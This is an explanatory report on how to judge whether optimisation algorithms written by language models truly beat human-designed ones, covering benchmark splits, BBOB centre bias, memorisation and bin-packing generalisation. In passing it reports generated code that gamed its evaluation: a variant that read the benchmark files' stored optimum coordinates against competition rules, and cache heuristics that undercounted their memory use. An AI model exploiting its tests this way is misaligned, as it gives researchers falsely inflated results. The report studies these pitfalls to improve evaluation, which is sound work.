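# How to tell whether an optimisation algorithm written by a language model beats a human-designed one

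## What is being compared when a language model writes an optimisation algorithm?

An optimisation algorithm searches a set of possible solutions for one that makes some quantity, the objective, as small or as large as possible. Exact methods can guarantee that they have found the best solution, but their running time often becomes impractical as the problem grows. Much practical work therefore relies on heuristics, which are rules that tend to find good solutions quickly but guarantee nothing. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no single algorithm performs best across all classes of problem. Someone therefore has to choose, adjust or invent an algorithm for the problem at hand, and for decades human specialists did this. Since 2023, language models have taken over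 part of this work by writing the algorithm's code. Researchers then compare the generated algorithm with a human-designed one, the baseline.

Online bin packing is a good first example because readers can follow it by hand. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A specific list of items is called an instance. The standard heuristics are First-Fit, which picks the first bin with enough room, and Best-Fit, which picks the fullest bin with enough room. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, describe both as priority functions, which score each bin based on its remaining room and the size of the item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score.

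Suppose bins hold 150 units and items have whole-number sizes from 20 to 100. An item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 60 units left and the next has 90. Best-Fit picks the first bin and leaves 10 units in it, which no later item can use. A priority function that a language model wrote for these item sizes scores the first bin 0.95 and the second 0.99, so the item goes into the second bin and leaves 40 units, which a later item may fill. Which choice is better depends on the items that arrive later, so comparing the two algorithms on one instance gives little evidence about which is better overall.

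The other example in this report is minimising an unknown function $f$ of $d$ real numbers, each between −5 and 5. The algorithm submits a point $x$, receives the value $f(x)$, and uses it to choose the next point. In practice each value may come from a slow simulation, so the algorithm gets a budget, for instance 10,000 function evaluations, and its result at any moment is the best-so-far value. The usual test bed is BBOB, a suite of 24 functions, each with many shifted and rotated instances. A leading human-designed algorithm for such problems is CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). It draws a batch of points from a bell-shaped distribution, moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better points, and draws again.

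CMA-ES makes random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. A solver run is one execution of a finished algorithm on one instance with one seed. Two solver runs of CMA-ES on the same instance with different seeds can produce very different results. Best-Fit makes no random choices, so its results vary only from instance to instance.

### The design loop

A single request to a language model rarely produces the algorithm that ends up in a publication. The model usually sits inside a loop, and the LLaMEA system, which van Stein and Bäck (2024), in *LLaMEA*, built for functions of the BBOB kind, shows the steps clearly:

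1. A prompt describes the task: write Python code that minimises a black-box function within a given budget. It includes a short example program, a plain random search, to show the expected format.
2. The model returns a name and the code of a candidate algorithm.
3. A test program runs the candidate on the design instances, the ones whose scores guide the search. LLaMEA uses three instances of each BBOB function in five dimensions and three seeds per instance, which makes 216 solver runs. Code that fails to execute scores zero.
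4. The test program condenses these runs into one number, the area over the convergence curve (AOCC). It lies between 0 and 1 and rewards an algorithm for finding good values early as well as for its final value.
5. The next prompt repeats the task, lists the names and scores of all earlier candidates, gives the full code of the best one, and ends: "Either refine or redesign to improve the algorithm."
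6. After 100 candidates the loop stops and returns the top scorer.

One complete pass through these steps is a design run. If each solver run uses 10,000 function evaluations, each candidate requires 2.16 million and the design run requires 216 million.

In symbols, let $q(a,i,r)$ be the quality of a solver run of algorithm $a$ on instance $i$ with seed $r$. With a set $I$ of design instances and a set $R$ of seeds, the loop computes

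$$\hat Q(a)=\frac{1}{|I|\,|R|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{r\in R} q(a,i,r)$$

for each of the candidates $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and returns the one with the largest $\hat Q$. A user cares about something else, namely $Q(a)$, the expected quality on instances that played no part in the design. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from the distance between $\hat Q$ and $Q$.

In earlier forms of the loop, the model wrote less. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which the model rewrites one function inside a human-written skeleton, over roughly a million samples. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name (EoH), which keeps a population of heuristics and evolves a plain-language idea together with the code for each. In LLaMEA, the model writes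 the whole algorithm.

Newer versions also leave more of the experimenting to the language model. *SimpleEvol* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of experiments and prompts it to record each result, work out why the design succeeded or failed, and plan the next experiment. In *ARES-LSHADE*, Naeem, Kabir and colleagues (2026) ran about thirty such experiments over several weeks, using a log and a file of research notes to carry findings from one session to the next.

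What a comparison can show depends on how much of the program the model wrote. The bin-packing function above, from FunSearch, shares its skeleton with Best-Fit, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the priority function. In the algorithm of Naeem and colleagues, the loop wrote only the rule that generates new trial points. The rest came from the previous year's competition winner, itself partly model-written, and from a local search that the researchers added afterwards. A win for the whole program is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one part.

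### Three different claims

The claim "a language model designed an algorithm that beats CMA-ES" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In the narrowest reading, the claim is that one finished program $a^*$ beats the baseline $b$, meaning $Q(a^*)>Q(b)$. Supporting it takes repeated solver runs of both algorithms on many test instances, with several seeds on each. Test instances are those left unused until the choice of algorithm is final. It makes no difference whether $a^*$ was the first program the language model wrote or the only success in fifty design runs. Van Stein and Bäck tested particular programs when they compared their best candidates with CMA-ES, using five instances and five seeds for each function.

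A broader reading is that the design method reliably produces such programs. The algorithm is then a random outcome, because another design run would have produced different code. If $A$ is the output of a design run, the claim is that $P\big(Q(A)>Q(b)\big)$ is high. Extra solver runs of one winner cannot support this claim, so one has to repeat the entire design run and test every output, including the poor ones.

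The results of Romera-Paredes and colleagues show how much these two readings can differ. On online bin packing, every design run of FunSearch beat the baseline. They also applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions it found a record set of 512 points, but only 4 of 140 design runs (under 3%) did so. The record is still valid, since anyone can check the 512 points, but FunSearch did not find it reliably. At that success rate, a group that did only five design runs would miss the record about 87% of the time.

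The third claim is that design method $M$ is better than design method $N$ when both have the same resources, i.e. $\mathbb{E}[Q(A_M)]>\mathbb{E}[Q(A_N)]$. Testing this requires repeated design runs of both methods with the same language model, design instances and design budget, preferably with more than one model and more than one family of problems. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between BAG, a method that gives the language model the code of existing algorithms to start from, and six other methods, including EoH and LLaMEA, on the 24 BBOB functions and 23 bit-string problems. Because this claim doesn't involve a human baseline, $M$ can beat $N$ even if the algorithms produced by both lose to CMA-ES.

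"The same resources" is also hard to define. BAG and the methods it is compared with propose equal numbers of complete algorithms, but BAG queries the language model fewer times, so their resources would not be equal if measured in queries. Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026) observe in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* that an "evaluation" in this literature may mean a call to the objective function, a sample from the model, a number of tokens, an accepted candidate or an amount of time. They recommend that studies report each separately.

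A published program does not change when the model that wrote it is retired, so anyone can still run it to test claims about it. Claims about a design method, however, apply to a particular model version and settings, and Chacón Sartori and colleagues warn that a provider's update can change what the model proposes. *BLADE* (2025), a benchmark suite for this field, accordingly treats design methods and the algorithms they generate as separate things to evaluate.

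### Why the loop makes evaluation harder

Someone who writes an algorithm by hand may adjust it until it does well on a familiar benchmark. A design run always selects for benchmark performance, and it does so among many more candidates. With the EoH settings for bin packing, 20 generations of up to 100 new heuristics each produce about 2,000 candidates, all scored on the same five instances. The winner's score therefore reflects luck on those instances as well as quality. Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, measured this effect in 40 LLaMEA design runs of 200 candidates each. The winners' AOCC was about 0.03 higher during design than on new instances of the same functions. Typical scores are between 0.5 and 0.6, so a difference of 0.03 is enough to reverse a close comparison.

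The model may also have read the benchmark, and perhaps its solutions, during training. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that in its own cap set experiments, any model trained after the FunSearch publication may have seen the record-breaking program. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 optimisation tasks drawn from published papers, the researchers gave each model only the title of a source paper and asked it to describe the problem and the algorithm. Claude Fable 5 showed familiarity with 103 of the papers, or 57.2%. But when the researchers removed every task that any model had recognised, which left 74, the leaders in solution quality kept their places. Familiarity with the papers therefore doesn't necessarily determine the ranking, though a test based on titles can't rule out subtler help.

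*Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect reassurance from a related task, in which a model writes test functions that imitate given ones. The model imitated new hybrid functions about as well as the well-known BBOB functions. But writing test functions is different from writing an optimiser, so I would not rely heavily on this result.

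An algorithm can also get answers more directly, by reading them from the benchmark's files. The problem files in the benchmark that Naeem and colleagues used contain the coordinates where each function's components reach their minimum. An early variant of their algorithm read those coordinates, started its local search there, and solved all 24 functions in small-budget tests. They removed it after recognising that it broke the competition's rule against looking inside the functions. The version they submitted succeeded in 510 of 744 solver runs.

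Even without any leak, the code may work well only under the conditions in which the loop scored it. In half of their design runs, Xu and colleagues used functions whose optimum lies at or near the centre of the search region. One winner from those runs had a bug that left some of its initial points as zeros, which put them exactly at the centre. It scored 0.80 on new centred instances but 0.43 when the optimum was moved elsewhere. After the researchers replaced the zeros with random points, it scored 0.44 in both cases, so the algorithm had been selected for an advantage that came from the bug.

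The bin-packing function's advantage also depends on the instances used to design it, though in a more defensible way. Herrmann and Pallez trace the advantage to two features of those instances, a minimum item size and a large number of items. With fewer than 90 items, the function does worse on average than Best-Fit.

A comparison can be unfair because an algorithm undercounts the resources it uses. In *Vulcan* (2025), a simple loop produced fifty heuristics for managing a computer's cache, and all fifty undercounted the memory they used for their own records. They exceeded their memory budget while the baselines kept to theirs, so the scores were not comparable.

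Human-designed algorithms can have these problems too. Xu and colleagues tested published algorithms on five-dimensional problems to see whether they relied too heavily on the optimum being at the centre of the search space. They flagged 1.9% of the generated algorithms and 45.8% of the human-designed ones. The two collections came about in different ways, so these figures do not show whether machine or human design is better in general. But they do show that a human-designed baseline needs the same scrutiny as a generated algorithm.

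### What a comparison has to fix

Before the first solver run, whoever makes the comparison has to decide:

- which instances guide the design, and which stay untouched until the algorithm is final;
- which human-designed algorithm serves as the baseline, in which implementation, and with how much tuning;
- how many instances, seeds and design runs to use, which depends on the claim;
- whether to measure the result at the end of the budget or throughout it, and whether the budget counts evaluations or seconds;
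- how to turn results on many instances into one verdict. An algorithm that saves one bin on each of nine instances and wastes twenty on the tenth wins on a count of instances and loses on the average.

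## How should benchmark instances be divided between design and testing?

To guard against the inflated scores of design runs, researchers usually divide the instances into three sets, a practice borrowed from machine learning. They use the design instances to guide the search and the validation instances to choose among finalists, such as the winners of ten design runs. They then finalise the code, its parameters and the method of analysis before running the chosen algorithm and the baseline on the test instances, only once.

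A small calculation shows why the finalists need their own set. Suppose ten finalists are equally good, with a true score of 0.550, and chance adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.010$ to each measured score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best of $k$ finalists is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=0.550+\sigma m_k,\qquad m_1=0,\quad m_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad m_{20}\approx 1.87,\quad m_{100}\approx 2.51.$$

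The top finalist will therefore score about 0.565. This does no harm if the researchers choose the finalist on a validation set, because the test set then gives a fresh estimate that averages 0.550. If they choose it on the test set, they publish a figure about 0.015 too high and compare it with a baseline that had only one try.

The same thing can happen slowly if a researcher tests an algorithm, changes the prompt, repeats the design run, tests again and keeps whichever version did better. After twenty equally good versions, the expected excess is 0.019. The test set has become a design set, even if the language model never saw a test score. If the system carries notes between sessions, any test score in them also reaches the model. The only solution is a new test set, which is easy to make when a program generates the instances. *BLADE* recommends 20 design and 50 test instances for one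 of its suites and supplies 1,000 in all, which leaves plenty for validation.

Design and test sets can contain the same instances even when they have different names. In an early version of their test, Xu and colleagues reused the random seeds from the design runs, so the algorithms designed on centred functions got exactly the same scores as they had during design. That version also derived each shift of the optimum from the algorithm's name, so a program and its corrected copy were tested on different instances. They fixed both errors by generating one set of instances in advance, with new seeds, and running every algorithm on it.

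### Degrees of novelty

Test instances can differ from the design instances in several ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Test instances | Example | What a win supports |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same generator | New shifts of the same functions | The algorithm is better on the kind of instance it was designed for |
| Larger sizes or dimensions | Designed in 5 dimensions, tested in 20 | The advantage survives growth up to the tested size |
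| Another distribution | Functions left out of the design, or an older benchmark collection | The advantage extends to the other kinds of instance in the test |
| Real problems | An engineering simulation | The algorithm is useful for that application |

An algorithm can pass one of these tests and fail another. Of the 45 algorithms that Xu and colleagues took from the LLaMEA experiments, 36 had the dimension hard-coded as five, so they could not run in ten dimensions. Testing them on more five-dimensional instances would not have revealed this. The generated bin-packing function that does worse than Best-Fit on short lists of items has a similar weakness.

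Changing the distribution of instances often hurts an algorithm's performance more than changing their size. *SimpleEvol* covers flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same row of machines and the algorithm chooses the order of the jobs. Stronger language models produced better heuristics on 64 new synthetic instances, but those gains did not carry over equally to Taillard's instances, a classical human-made collection. *SimpleEvol* also covers two routing problems, where the test instances differed from the design instances mainly in size and all came from the same uniform generator. Success on these is evidence that a heuristic works on larger problems of the same kind, but little evidence that it works when delivery addresses cluster in towns.

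Researchers can also test separately on instances whose combinations of features occurred during design and on instances whose combinations did not, as *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) does. Separating the two is more informative than calling both "unseen" because, as *EoH-S* (2025) notes, a heuristic that excels on most design instances often fails on other distributions or sizes.

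For real-world problems, the time each evaluation takes usually determines the split. *BLADE* includes the design of photonic structures, which control light. These evaluations are slow, so *BLADE* recommends small versions of the problem for the design run and larger, harder ones for the final test. A win then supports the claim that the algorithm both scales to larger problems and is useful in practice, but only for that type of structure.

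### What a new BBOB instance tests

BBOB makes its instances by transforming 24 base functions. For many of them the recipe is roughly

$$f_i(x)=g\big(R_i(x-o_i)\big)+c_i,$$

where $g$ is the base function, $o_i$ moves the optimum, $R_i$ rotates the space and $c_i$ changes the objective value. The simplest base function is the sphere, $g(z)=z_1^2+\dots+z_d^2$. In two dimensions, one instance may have its lowest point at (1, 2) and another at (−3, 0.5), but both are the same round bowl. Rotation changes nothing for a bowl. It matters for a function with a long, narrow valley: once the valley runs diagonally, an algorithm that adjusts one coordinate at a time loses its advantage.

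A new instance of a function from the design set therefore tests whether the algorithm copes with a shift and a rotation, not whether it copes with a new kind of landscape. *MA-BBOB* (Vermetten, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for algorithm selectors, models that predict which existing algorithm will do best on a function. Splitting BBOB by instance makes the design and test sets very similar, so the result is probably too optimistic. When a whole function is left out of the design set, selectors tend to do poorly on it, because the makers of BBOB gave each function a different difficulty. The same reasoning applies to generated algorithms. LLaMEA's design instances cover all 24 functions, so BBOB has no function left over for the stricter test.

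New instances of a function are still useful for testing because they are not exact copies. Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *BBOB Instance Analysis*, ran eight algorithms 50 times on each of 500 instances of every function in five dimensions. Random search was the only algorithm that performed almost the same on all instances of a function. But when they described each instance by numerical features of its landscape, such as how well a quadratic model fits a sample of points, most instances of a function formed a tight cluster. Testing on several instances of a function therefore gives a better estimate of performance on that function, but it does not replace testing on other functions.

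The BBOB suite has faults of its own. For most functions, the optimum lies at a uniformly random point of $[-4,4]^d$, although the search domain is $[-5,5]^d$. This inner cube fills only $0.8^d$ of the domain's volume, which is 33% in five dimensions and 11% in ten. Exceptions include the linear slope, which has its optimum in a corner, and Rosenbrock's function, which confines it to a smaller region. Averaged over 500 instances, the functions also have lower values near the centre, so an algorithm that starts there tends to have an early advantage.

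BBOB's bounds are also ambiguous. Its makers defined the functions on an unbounded space, but many users treat $[-5,5]^d$ as a hard limit. Long and colleagues point out that the public archive of BBOB results doesn't record which interpretation a study used. Two published results on the same function may therefore be for different problems.

Finally, models trained on BBOB transfer poorly to other functions. Vermetten, Ye and colleagues trained an algorithm selector on BBOB and found that it transferred poorly even to mixtures of the same functions. *BLADE* reports poor transfer to the functions of the CEC competitions, another common test bed. These results show that BBOB's 24 functions, though varied, are a small sample of possible problems. However, they concern models that choose algorithms or predict their performance, so a generated algorithm might not fail in the same way.

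### How MA-BBOB and SBOX-COST change the test

MA-BBOB replaces the 24 functions with mixtures of them. The generator draws a weight $W_i$ for each function, sets most weights to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. It then moves every component so that all their optima coincide at one point, which it draws uniformly from the whole of $[-5,5]^d$. If $e_i(x)$ is the amount by which component $i$ exceeds its own minimum at $x$, the mixture is

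$$F(x)=10^{\,10s(x)-8},\qquad s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{24}W_i\,\frac{\max(\log_{10}e_i(x),-8)+8}{S_i},$$

where the constants $S_i$ put the components on a similar scale. Take an equal mixture of the sphere ($S=11.0$) and Rastrigin's function ($S=12.3$), which has many local minima. At a point where the sphere's excess is 0.01 and Rastrigin's is 100, the scaled terms are 0.545 and 0.813. Their mean is 0.679, so $F(x)\approx 0.06$. A plain average would be about 50, almost all of it from Rastrigin's function. The logarithm prevents the component with the largest numbers from dominating.

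This gives researchers as many new functions as they want and removes the empty rim. However, Vermetten and colleagues accept that moving the optimum close to a boundary can push interesting parts of a function outside the domain.

The 50 test mixtures that *BLADE* recommends mostly recombine functions that are already in the design set. At the generator's default setting, a mixture contains 3.6 of the 24 component functions on average, so each function has a 15% chance of appearing in it. The chance that a given function appears in none of 20 design mixtures is $0.85^{20}\approx 4\%$, so a typical design set contains about 23 of the 24. Such a test is harder than a new shift of a known function but easier than a new family of functions.

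Dietrich and Doerr (2024), in *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, give a stronger reason for caution, which is that the mixtures are rarely more extreme than the functions they combine. They generated 11,800 mixtures in two dimensions and another 11,800 in five, and computed 29 landscape features for each. In a two-dimensional projection of these features, the mixtures filled large gaps between the BBOB functions but almost never fell outside the region those functions enclose. Mixtures of many components were also very similar to one another.

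Greater variety alone did not solve the transfer problem. Dietrich and Doerr trained some selectors on random mixtures and others on sets chosen for diversity. The selectors trained on random mixtures did better on random test mixtures, while those trained on diverse sets generally did better on diverse test sets. The match between training and test distributions mattered most, though larger training sets reduced the performance lost to a mismatch. If generated algorithms behave similarly, which would need testing, a win on 50 draws from MA-BBOB is mainly evidence of how an algorithm performs on that benchmark.

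SBOX-COST addresses the placement of optima and the ambiguity about bounds. It keeps the 24 BBOB functions but returns infinity outside $[-5,5]^d$ and spreads the optima of 17 of them over the full domain. Vermetten, López-Ibáñez and colleagues (2023) used it in *Analysis of modular CMA-ES on strict box-constrained problems* to compare versions of CMA-ES that differed in starting point and bound handling. In 20 dimensions, a version that started from a random point and did not correct out-of-bounds points performed clearly worse than the others on SBOX-COST, a difference that did not appear on BBOB. On BBOB's linear slope, a version without bound handling solved the problem by taking larger and larger steps until it left the domain past the correct corner.

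*Patterns of Convergence and Bound Constraint Violation in Differential Evolution* (2023) gives a likely reason why BBOB hides such defects. BBOB's optima rarely lie near a boundary, so the code that repairs out-of-bounds points matters only early in a run. On SBOX-COST, that code matters throughout the run. But SBOX-COST has the same 24 landscapes as BBOB, and seven of its functions keep BBOB's placement of optima, so it cannot show that an algorithm works well on unfamiliar functions.

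### When the centre gives the answer away

Centre bias means that an algorithm favours the middle of the domain whatever the objective is. A one-dimensional example shows how much it can distort a comparison. Let the domain be $[-5,5]$ and the objective $(x-o)^2$, with an unknown optimum $o$. Each algorithm may try five points. Algorithm A starts near the centre and stays there: it tries −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Algorithm B tries −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The average best value, where lower is better, depends on where the optima lie:

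| Range of the optima | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| −4 to 4, as in BBOB | 2.26 | 0.33 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.27 | 0.33 |

A's average error is a sixteenth of B's when the optima are near the centre, but almost thirteen times B's when they are spread over the whole domain. Placing the optima within BBOB's range is enough to reverse the ranking here, but A's error is then only about half as large as when they reach the edges.

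The same reversal occurs with published optimisers. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) compared optimisers for building design, including the human-designed Harris hawks optimisation (HHO). In 30 dimensions, HHO came first on functions with centred optima and last on the same functions after they were shifted and rotated. It finished in the lower half on three engineering problems. This is one algorithm and three problems, but the shifted functions better predicted HHO's practical performance.

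Centre bias can enter generated code through an ordinary-looking constant. One program that Xu and colleagues studied was a particle swarm, in which candidate solutions move through the domain with a velocity. The code capped the velocity at 5 in each coordinate, the same as the distance from the boundary to the centre, so a particle that moved inwards from the boundary at full speed landed on the centre. Xu and colleagues then changed only the cap, lowering it to 4.7. The program's AOCC on shifted functions hardly changed, from 0.388 to 0.394. On centred functions it fell from 0.738 to 0.416, which means that nearly half of the original score had come from the cap matching the distance to the centre.

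However, starting at the centre is not always a fault. Another generated program, a version of CMA-ES, also started there, and its score on shifted functions fell from 0.496 to 0.231 when Xu and colleagues gave it a random starting point. If the optimum can be anywhere, the centre is on average closer to it than a random point is, and an algorithm that moves away freely can benefit from this. Starting at the centre is a fault only if it stops helping once the optimum has moved.

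A drop in performance after a shift doesn't prove bias either. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) found that CMA-ES variants did best with a central optimum whatever their type of bias. Kůdela's shift-ratio test, described in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), therefore looks for a large drop. It uses 13 functions, runs the algorithm on the original and a shifted version of each, and takes the geometric mean of the error ratios:

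$$\rho=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{13}\frac{\text{error on shifted function }j}{\text{error on original function }j}\Big)^{1/13}.$$

A ratio near 1 is normal, and a ratio above 10 counts as centre bias. This threshold can miss biased programs. Xu and colleagues found one with a ratio of only 6.6 in ten dimensions, but its AOCC in five dimensions fell from 0.776 to 0.476 after the shift. Reporting the shifted score next to the ratio would catch such cases.

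Design instances need moving optima too, because they determine which programs are kept. Of Xu and colleagues' 40 design runs, half used centred functions and half applied a new random shift in every solver run. A biased program was the best found so far at some point in six of the centred design runs and three of the shifted ones. Five of those six centred runs still had a biased program at the end, while better unbiased programs replaced the biased ones in all three shifted runs. The numbers are small, and the difference between the final programs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But random shifts add almost no work, so there is little reason to wait for stronger evidence before using them.

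Xu and colleagues recommend keeping and reporting the instances that an algorithm exploits, since removing them hides a fact about the algorithm that a user would want to know. They describe an earlier case in which a generated algorithm sampled near the origin and did well on two BBOB functions, F9 and F19, whose optima lie close to that point. The researchers in that case excluded those instances.

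### Memorised benchmarks and newly written functions

BBOB's code is public, and an instance number always produces the same shift and rotation. A language model may therefore have read the formulas, many papers about them and the code that determines where each optimum lies. Fresh random shifts make remembered coordinates useless, but a remembered formula could still lead the model to write an algorithm that suits BBOB's 24 functions in particular. General knowledge, such as the fact that CMA-ES handles narrow valleys well, is not a problem, because human designers have read the same papers.

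One way to look for memorisation is to compare scores on public and newly generated instances, and to do so for the baseline as well:

$$\Delta=\big(Q_{\text{public}}(a)-Q_{\text{new}}(a)\big)-\big(Q_{\text{public}}(b)-Q_{\text{new}}(b)\big).$$

Suppose the generated algorithm $a$ scores 0.60 on the public instances and 0.54 on new ones, while the baseline $b$, CMA-ES, falls from 0.57 to 0.55. The new instances are somewhat harder for both, but the generated algorithm loses 0.04 more. That extra loss could come from memorisation or from selection on public instances during the design run. Either way, the public score is a poor guide to performance on other instances. Naeem and colleagues, whose loop once exploited the stored positions of minima, suggest as a further safeguard that every submission declare which fields of the problem data its algorithm reads, and how.

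Researchers need test functions that the language model has not seen, because it may remember the formulas of known ones. *Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* creates 24 hybrids for this purpose by arranging the 24 BBOB functions in a ring and mixing each equally with its neighbour. The original formulas may still be in the training data, but the combined landscapes probably are not. The same work also tests imitations written by the language model. Seven existing optimisers ranked similarly on the imitations and on the originals, which suggests that such functions can stand in for known ones. The main experiments used only two and three dimensions.

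Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Benchmark*, used a language model to evolve an entire benchmark suite. Their loop rewards a function for resembling a set of target problems and for separating ten existing algorithms, measured by the standard deviation of the algorithms' average results. If three algorithms have normalised results of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.38. For 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.08, so the first function earns the higher reward for separation. Wang and colleagues also found that, without explicit instructions to vary the landscapes, the model tended to write very similar functions, so a newly written function does not necessarily pose new difficulties. They added seven kinds of advice about landscape construction to the prompt.

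Selecting functions that separate algorithms creates a subtler problem for a comparison with a human baseline. CMA-ES is one of the ten algorithms in the pool, so functions on which it does unusually badly are more likely to enter the suite. A newly generated algorithm could beat CMA-ES on such a suite partly because it was not in the pool and nobody selected functions for its failures.

*An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (Ono, Harada and Miura, 2026) shows that benchmark functions can be deliberately selected to favour either of two algorithms. The researchers asked a language model for five-dimensional functions on which a genetic algorithm beats differential evolution, another classical method, and for functions with the opposite result. In both cases, they found functions on which the chosen algorithm won more than 80%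 of trials. The method is useful for learning where each algorithm is weak, which was their aim, but such a suite would be worthless as a neutral test. Anyone building a new suite to compare a generated algorithm with a baseline should therefore finish it before running either algorithm on it, and should publish the rule used to keep or discard functions.

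## Do generated algorithms keep their advantage on unfamiliar instances?

Many generated algorithms lose their advantage on unfamiliar instances. Some of the algorithms that LLaMEA designed in five dimensions lose to human-designed ones in higher dimensions, but the most detailed evidence comes from online bin packing. In their original publications, the FunSearch and EoH heuristics beat Best-Fit on a narrow range of instances. EoH's tests, for example, used 30 instances whose item sizes all came from one probability distribution. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran five of these generated heuristics and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets to find out which were specialists, good on one kind of instance, and which were generalists, reasonably good on many kinds.

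The hand-designed heuristics were First-Fit, Best-Fit and three others. Worst-Fit picks the emptiest open bin, Almost Worst-Fit tries the second-emptiest first, and Next-Fit keeps only one bin open at a time. The generated heuristics came from two kinds of design instance:

| Heuristic | Design instances | Where it puts an item |
|---|---|---|
| FS1 (FunSearch) | 20 lists of 120 items, uniform sizes from 20 to 100, bins of 150 | A bin that will have at most 7 units left; otherwise the first bin that will have more than 21 |
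| FS2 (FunSearch) | As for FS1 | The fullest bin if the fit is tight; otherwise usually the next fullest |
| FSW (FunSearch) | 5 lists of 5,000 items, Weibull sizes, bins of 100 | A perfect fit; otherwise usually the emptiest open bin, if it will have more than about 20 units left; otherwise a new bin |
| EoH | As for FSW | A near-perfect fit; otherwise usually a bin with room for about two such items |
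| EoC (from the EoH publication, evolved as code only) | As for FSW | A tight fit or a roomy bin, but never a new bin while an open one has room |

FS1 is the function from the earlier example with bins of 150 units. The item sizes here follow a humped Weibull distribution with a mean of about 40, and only about 8% of items are smaller than 20.

Sim and colleagues used three metrics. The main one was average excess, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity. If the items add up to 9,000 units and a bin holds 150, the bound is 60 bins, and an algorithm that uses 63 has an excess of 5%. The second, Falkenauer fitness, averages a power of each bin's fill level, so one full bin and one nearly empty bin score higher than two half-full ones. If the power is 2, fill levels of 100% and 20% score 0.52, while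 60% and 60% score 0.36. The third was the share of instances on which a heuristic used the fewest bins, counting ties as wins.

Best-Fit ranked first on average excess over the lower bound and led on all but two datasets. FS1 came second without being the sole leader on any dataset, and EoC came fourth. The results section puts FS2 eighth, but the conclusion puts EoH there. FSW was the worst heuristic on every dataset, with an average excess of 113.21% against 5.85% for Best-Fit. Where the lower bound is 100 bins, FSW would use about 213 and Best-Fit about 106. Falkenauer fitness showed the same pattern. On the median dataset, Best-Fit won or tied on 92% of instances, EoC on 50% and First-Fit on 18%. EoH won or tied on 81% of the instances in one dataset, but four other heuristics had a lower average excess there, so wins and averages can disagree.

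The same programs beat Best-Fit on instances like those used in their design. On Weibull lists of 5,000 items, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of 0.69% for FSW and 0.75% for EoH, compared with 4.14% for Best-Fit. On one set of lists with uniformly distributed item sizes, the excess was 2.47% for FS1 and 4.94% for Best-Fit.

### How specialisation gets into the code

Best-Fit led on all but two datasets. FS2 was best on Scholl-1, and EoC was best on a collection of Weibull lists with a million items each. These are the only datasets in which every bin has a capacity between 100 and 150 units, as in the design instances. In the other datasets, capacities go up to 1.5 million.

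Capacity matters because the generated formulas contain fixed numbers. FS2 gives a bin with room $b$ for an item of size $s$ the score $1000-b(b-s)$. For the fullest bin that can take the item, it changes the score to

$$s\,\big(1000-b(b-s)\big)-(b-s)^4.$$

If an item has size 50 and two open bins have 60 and 90 units left, the scores are 10,000 and −2,600, so the item goes into the first bin. In hundredths of a unit, the item has size 5,000 and the bins have 6,000 and 9,000 left. The packing problem is the same, but the scores are now about −1,030 billion and −36 million, so the item goes into the second bin. Best-Fit chooses the first bin in either unit.

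FS1 also contains fixed thresholds, but they do less harm. In a bin of 10,000 units, almost any placement leaves more than 21 units, so FS1's special rule rarely applies and it behaves much like First-Fit, a good general-purpose heuristic. This probably explains why FS1 came second.

The ranking also depends on the choice of datasets. Sim and colleagues deliberately left out two datasets that matched the distribution used to design FS1 and FS2. Most of the remaining instances have at most about 1,000 items, whereas the Weibull heuristics were selected on lists of 5,000 items. The overall ranking adds up the excess per dataset, so a dataset of 10 instances counts as much as one of 3,840. A different choice of datasets could therefore change the middle of the ranking, but FSW would probably still come last.

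### Tuned constants and made-to-order instances

Sim and colleagues tested whether better values for the fixed numbers would help. They used irace, a program that searches for good parameter values, with five instances per heuristic drawn from that heuristic's design distribution. Across the whole benchmark, tuning changed the average excess only slightly in relative terms, reducing it by less than 1% for FS2 and FSW and increasing it by 2.5% for FS1 and 1% for EoH. For EoC, they tried every combination of its two constants within a small range and found nothing better. Five instances were evidently too few, because tuning made FS1 worse even on its own distribution. Its excess on the uniform lists rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly more than Best-Fit's.

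Sim and colleagues suggest that no amount of tuning can help heuristics this specialised. I think their experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because they tuned only on the original distributions. Tuning the constants on the new datasets might have helped.

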